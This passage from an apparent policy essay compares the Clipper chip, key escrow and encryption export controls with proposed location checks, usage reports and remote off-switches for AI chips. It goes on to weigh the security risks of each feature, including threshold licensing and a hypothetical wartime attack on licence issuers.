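The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held one part of each chip's key, and a division of the Treasury held the other. Each part was an 80-bit number that revealed nothing by itself, so a thief who stole one would still have 2⁸⁰ possible keys to try. Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today* adds that the people who held the parts could not decode calls, and that officers had to erase a chip's key when their authority to listen ended. But both agencies answered to the president, so the split protected users better against a rogue official than against an administration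 determined to abuse the system.

In 1994 Blaze found a flaw in a related encryption card for computers. It let a user exchange strongly encrypted messages with legitimate devices while preventing officials from recovering the key. Denning, who reviewed the programme, and Smid, who managed it, replied that exploiting the flaw took about 42 minutes, too long for a live telephone call. NIST (1994) maintained that the technology had met its basic design objective.

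The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip was mainly a problem for the police, but Nvidia makes it sound like a danger to users by writing that researchers found flaws that "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software". According to a news story that Koontz (1994) reposted, Blaze said the flaw would not let a third party break into a conversation. The flaw is better evidence that a chip's owner may cheat a check than that hackers will take over the chip. Nvidia's complaint about centralised vulnerabilities is stronger, because a growing database of users' keys would have attracted spies. Blaze also considers this a fundamental problem with the scheme.

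### Why Washington dropped Clipper

Few people wanted Clipper products. AT&T was the only company to build a complete one, and it cost over $1,000. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. Software encryption was becoming almost free, while Clipper needed a special chip that cost $26 once programmed, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*.

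The wider policy, known as key escrow, outlasted the chip. In 1996 the administration proposed that private companies, rather than federal agencies, hold the keys. It also offered to let companies export stronger encryption for two years if they promised to build products with recoverable keys. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop such products, though some may have joined only to get the export permission. The government abandoned key escrow around the end of 1997.

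To find out why, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the dispute. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* concludes that the decisive reason was the industry's fear of losing foreign markets. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice". Richard George, a former NSA technical director, disagreed and thought court rulings mattered most. The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and several had reputations to defend. But the timing supports Jarvis and Martin's conclusion. Key escrow survived for about three years after Blaze's discovery, but ended soon after the European Commission rejected it and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it.

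The industry may have been wrong about its foreign customers. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim. Baker suggested that the Turkish authorities could have held the keys for a product sold in Turkey. Chip companies now make a similar claim about location checks. Clipper's failure shows that such a claim can defeat a policy even if nobody has shown that it is true.

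### Limits on exporting strong encryption

American law treated encryption products as munitions, so a company generally needed a State Department licence to export them. From 1992, mass-market software could avoid this requirement if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. The limit was 512 bits for the different kind of key that two computers use to agree on a secret.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at MIT broke such a key in eight days with an $83,000 computer that tried about 830,000 keys a second, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The computer would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 2,700 years.

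The export limits weakened security inside the United States too. Netscape sold Americans a browser in shops with strong encryption, but limited the version on its website to 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Other companies preferred to sell one version everywhere.

Critics argued that the export controls were pointless because foreign companies already sold strong encryption. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. By March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had found 1,181 products worldwide. But the company had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products for which it had brochures. The National Research Council read some of the brochures for foreign products and found serious weaknesses in the products,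 one of which accepted a single-character password.

The Council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad. American companies dominated the software market, and few foreign companies built encryption into programs that people already used. However, the controls could not stop major powers from designing their own encryption, and some foreign targets of American intelligence already used practically unbreakable codes.

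Estimates of lost sales came mainly from the companies' trade groups. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that put known losses at $160 million in 1993. That year the Business Software Alliance said $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project forecast that $3 billion to $6 billion in encryption sales would be at risk in 2000, along with $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of associated computer systems. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A customer might buy a word processor that included encryption without caring about the encryption, and customers who chose foreign products rarely explained why. The Council recommended relaxing the controls gradually, but warned that simply ending them would not guarantee American companies foreign sales.

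Opponents also went to court. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, holding that computer code is speech. That year a judge in Washington dismissed the case of Phil Karn, who wanted to export a disk containing code from a book that had already sold more than 1,500 copies abroad. These cases would help chipmakers less because a physical chip is not speech, though chipmakers might argue that the government cannot force them to write firmware.

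In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to non-government customers in most countries after a one-time review. Many websites and browsers still accepted the old 512-bit keys in 2015, although companies no longer had a legal reason to offer them. That year researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker force some web connections to use those keys, which were by then easy to break.

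### Where the comparison with AI chips holds

Encryption software was hard to control because anyone could copy it. Philip Zimmermann's free program PGP spread around the world soon after its release, despite the export rules. The National Research Council thought that encryption hardware, by contrast, could be controlled in much the same way as ordinary weapons. AI chips are also hardware, and Ball ranks the best of them among the most difficult goods anyone has ever made. The comparison with encryption software fits AI models much better, because once someone leaks or publishes a model, people can copy it as easily as PGP.

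Clipper also had far better substitutes than Nvidia's chips do. A criminal could use free software instead of buying a Clipper telephone, but a Chinese developer who gives up Nvidia's chips has to find Huawei's Ascend chips, which are scarce. The export controls on encryption had an effect even though foreign products existed, which is somewhat encouraging for governing only Western chips. Their history is less encouraging about China itself, the country the United States most wants to restrain, because China has the money and the engineers to make its own chips, just as the major powers could write their own codes.

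AI chips also have different buyers. Clipper could succeed only if millions of people chose it, and it was of little use to a caller unless the person at the other end had a compatible device. A few cloud companies and AI developers buy a large share of AI chips, and a law could require the checks whether or not customers asked for them. But large companies are also better at fighting regulation. Microsoft led much of the lobbying against key escrow, and Nvidia has at least as much reason to oppose an off-switch.

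Clipper was meant to let officials hear what people said. A location check shows only roughly where a chip is, not what it is doing, so most of the privacy objection to Clipper does not apply to it, though it does apply to detailed reports on how chips are used. O'Gara and colleagues support research on such features, but they accept that people will be sceptical of proposals that sound like Clipper, and they call for strong protections against abuse by governments.

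Clipper's designers also had to keep its algorithm secret, because a manufacturer who knew the details could have built compatible telephones that left no key for officials. A location check does not need a secret design, because it relies on a different private key in each chip. Nvidia could publish the full method and let outsiders look for flaws.

The browser example is a closer parallel. A rule that covered only exported AI chips could still affect American data centres if Nvidia found it cheaper to make one version for everyone. This would hardly matter for a location check, since an American owner could leave it unused. But chips in Texas might also end up with an inactive off-switch meant for chips in Malaysia.

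### What an attacker could do with each feature

Nvidia's warning about single points of failure applies mainly to off-switches, but the lighter features carry risks of their own.

| Feature | What an attacker could gain | Main protection | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reply | Approximate or false positions of chips | Imprecise answers, and no automatic shutdown | Flaws in the software that answers |
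| Usage report | Clues to a developer's research | The owner keeps the details and reports only totals | Proving that the totals are honest |
| Remote off-switch | Power to stop many chips | Several key holders and long licences | An attack on the whole licensing system |

Hoefer warns that features that "call home" could expose chips to targeted attacks. Any software that answers outside messages might contain a mistake that lets an intruder in. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the program small and separate from customers' work, but they cannot eliminate it. Chip owners already depend on Nvidia's signature for firmware, so a thief who stole Nvidia's signing key and got into a data centre could perhaps disable even chips with no governance features. A location check adds to this existing risk, so it makes sense to compare it with that risk rather than with a perfectly secure chip.

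Usage reports could cause harm even if the attacker never touched a chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that spies already target computing hardware, and that reporting features might give them another way to reach highly confidential work. If the reports leaked, developers might also learn of their rivals' breakthroughs and advance faster, which would defeat one purpose of the rules. A regulator that collected detailed records from every large developer would have a database as tempting to attackers as Clipper's. It could collect only totals instead, such as the number of operations each month, but would then need another way to detect false totals.

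Off-switches are much harder to make safe. The thousands of locks in the design from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would stop a smuggler from running a chip without a licence, but they would not protect an honest owner from someone who had seized control of licensing. They would even make an attack on the licence issuer worse, because the owner would find it as hard as a smuggler would to get the chip working again.

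Requiring several parties to approve each licence, which the same paper mentions, would help more. Clipper's two-part keys used a simple version of this idea. An off-switch has to guard against two opposite dangers, since one attacker may want to issue false licences and another may want to stop real ones. If there are *n* key holders and any *k* of them can approve a licence, then:

keys needed to forge a licence = *k*

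key holders needed to block every licence = *n* − *k* + 1

If there were two key holders and both had to approve, as with Clipper, an attacker would have to steal both keys to forge a licence but could block every licence by disabling one holder. With five holders, any three of whom could approve, an attacker would have to defeat three to do either. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three were compromised would be about 0.1%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because five governments that used the same software could all be compromised through the same flaw.

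Other parts of the design are also unfinished. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) asks how secure the protected areas of existing AI chips are, and how to update governance firmware on a working chip without creating a vulnerability. Updates are necessary because engineers will find mistakes after the chips ship. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that it takes time to develop chip features that don't harm a chip's efficiency or security.

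The export-grade keys still in use in 2015 suggest that designers should also plan how to remove a feature before they install it. The waiver in Huizenga's text for the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department drop its requirements, but dropping them would not by itself remove anything from chips already in use.

### A wartime attack on governed chips

One-sided governance would make an off-switch more dangerous in a war. Suppose that all new Western-designed chips needed a fresh licence every 90 days, Huawei's Ascends needed none, and the United States and China went to war. China could try to destroy the licence issuer's keys or cut off its servers, rather than break into American data centres one by one. If it succeeded and expiry dates were evenly spread, about 1% of the chips would stop working each day, and half would have stopped after 45 days.

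The United States could not switch off Chinese chips in return, but it could still attack Chinese data centres through their networks or power supplies, so China would have some reason to hold back. Putting off-switches on both countries' chips would make the threat more equal but might also tempt each government to strike first.

Owners could protect themselves by keeping spare licences offline. A year's supply would give the issuer a year to recover from an attack, but a smuggler who obtained the chips and their spare licences could also use the chips for a year. Spare licences would therefore suit American data centres, which inspectors can visit, better than exported chips. The government could also exempt military chips, though armed forces that rent commercial computing power would still be exposed.

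If off-switches were built only into exported chips, the risk would fall mainly on America's allies and customers. A buyer in the Gulf would notice that American companies had not accepted the same risk.

A location check that cannot stop a chip would give attackers much less to exploit. China could block the signals so that thousands of legitimate chips stopped reporting, which would hide smuggled chips among them and waste investigators' time, but the data centres would keep running. Stolen location records might help China find small or secret military sites, but it would learn little new about the largest data centres, which are hard to hide anyway.
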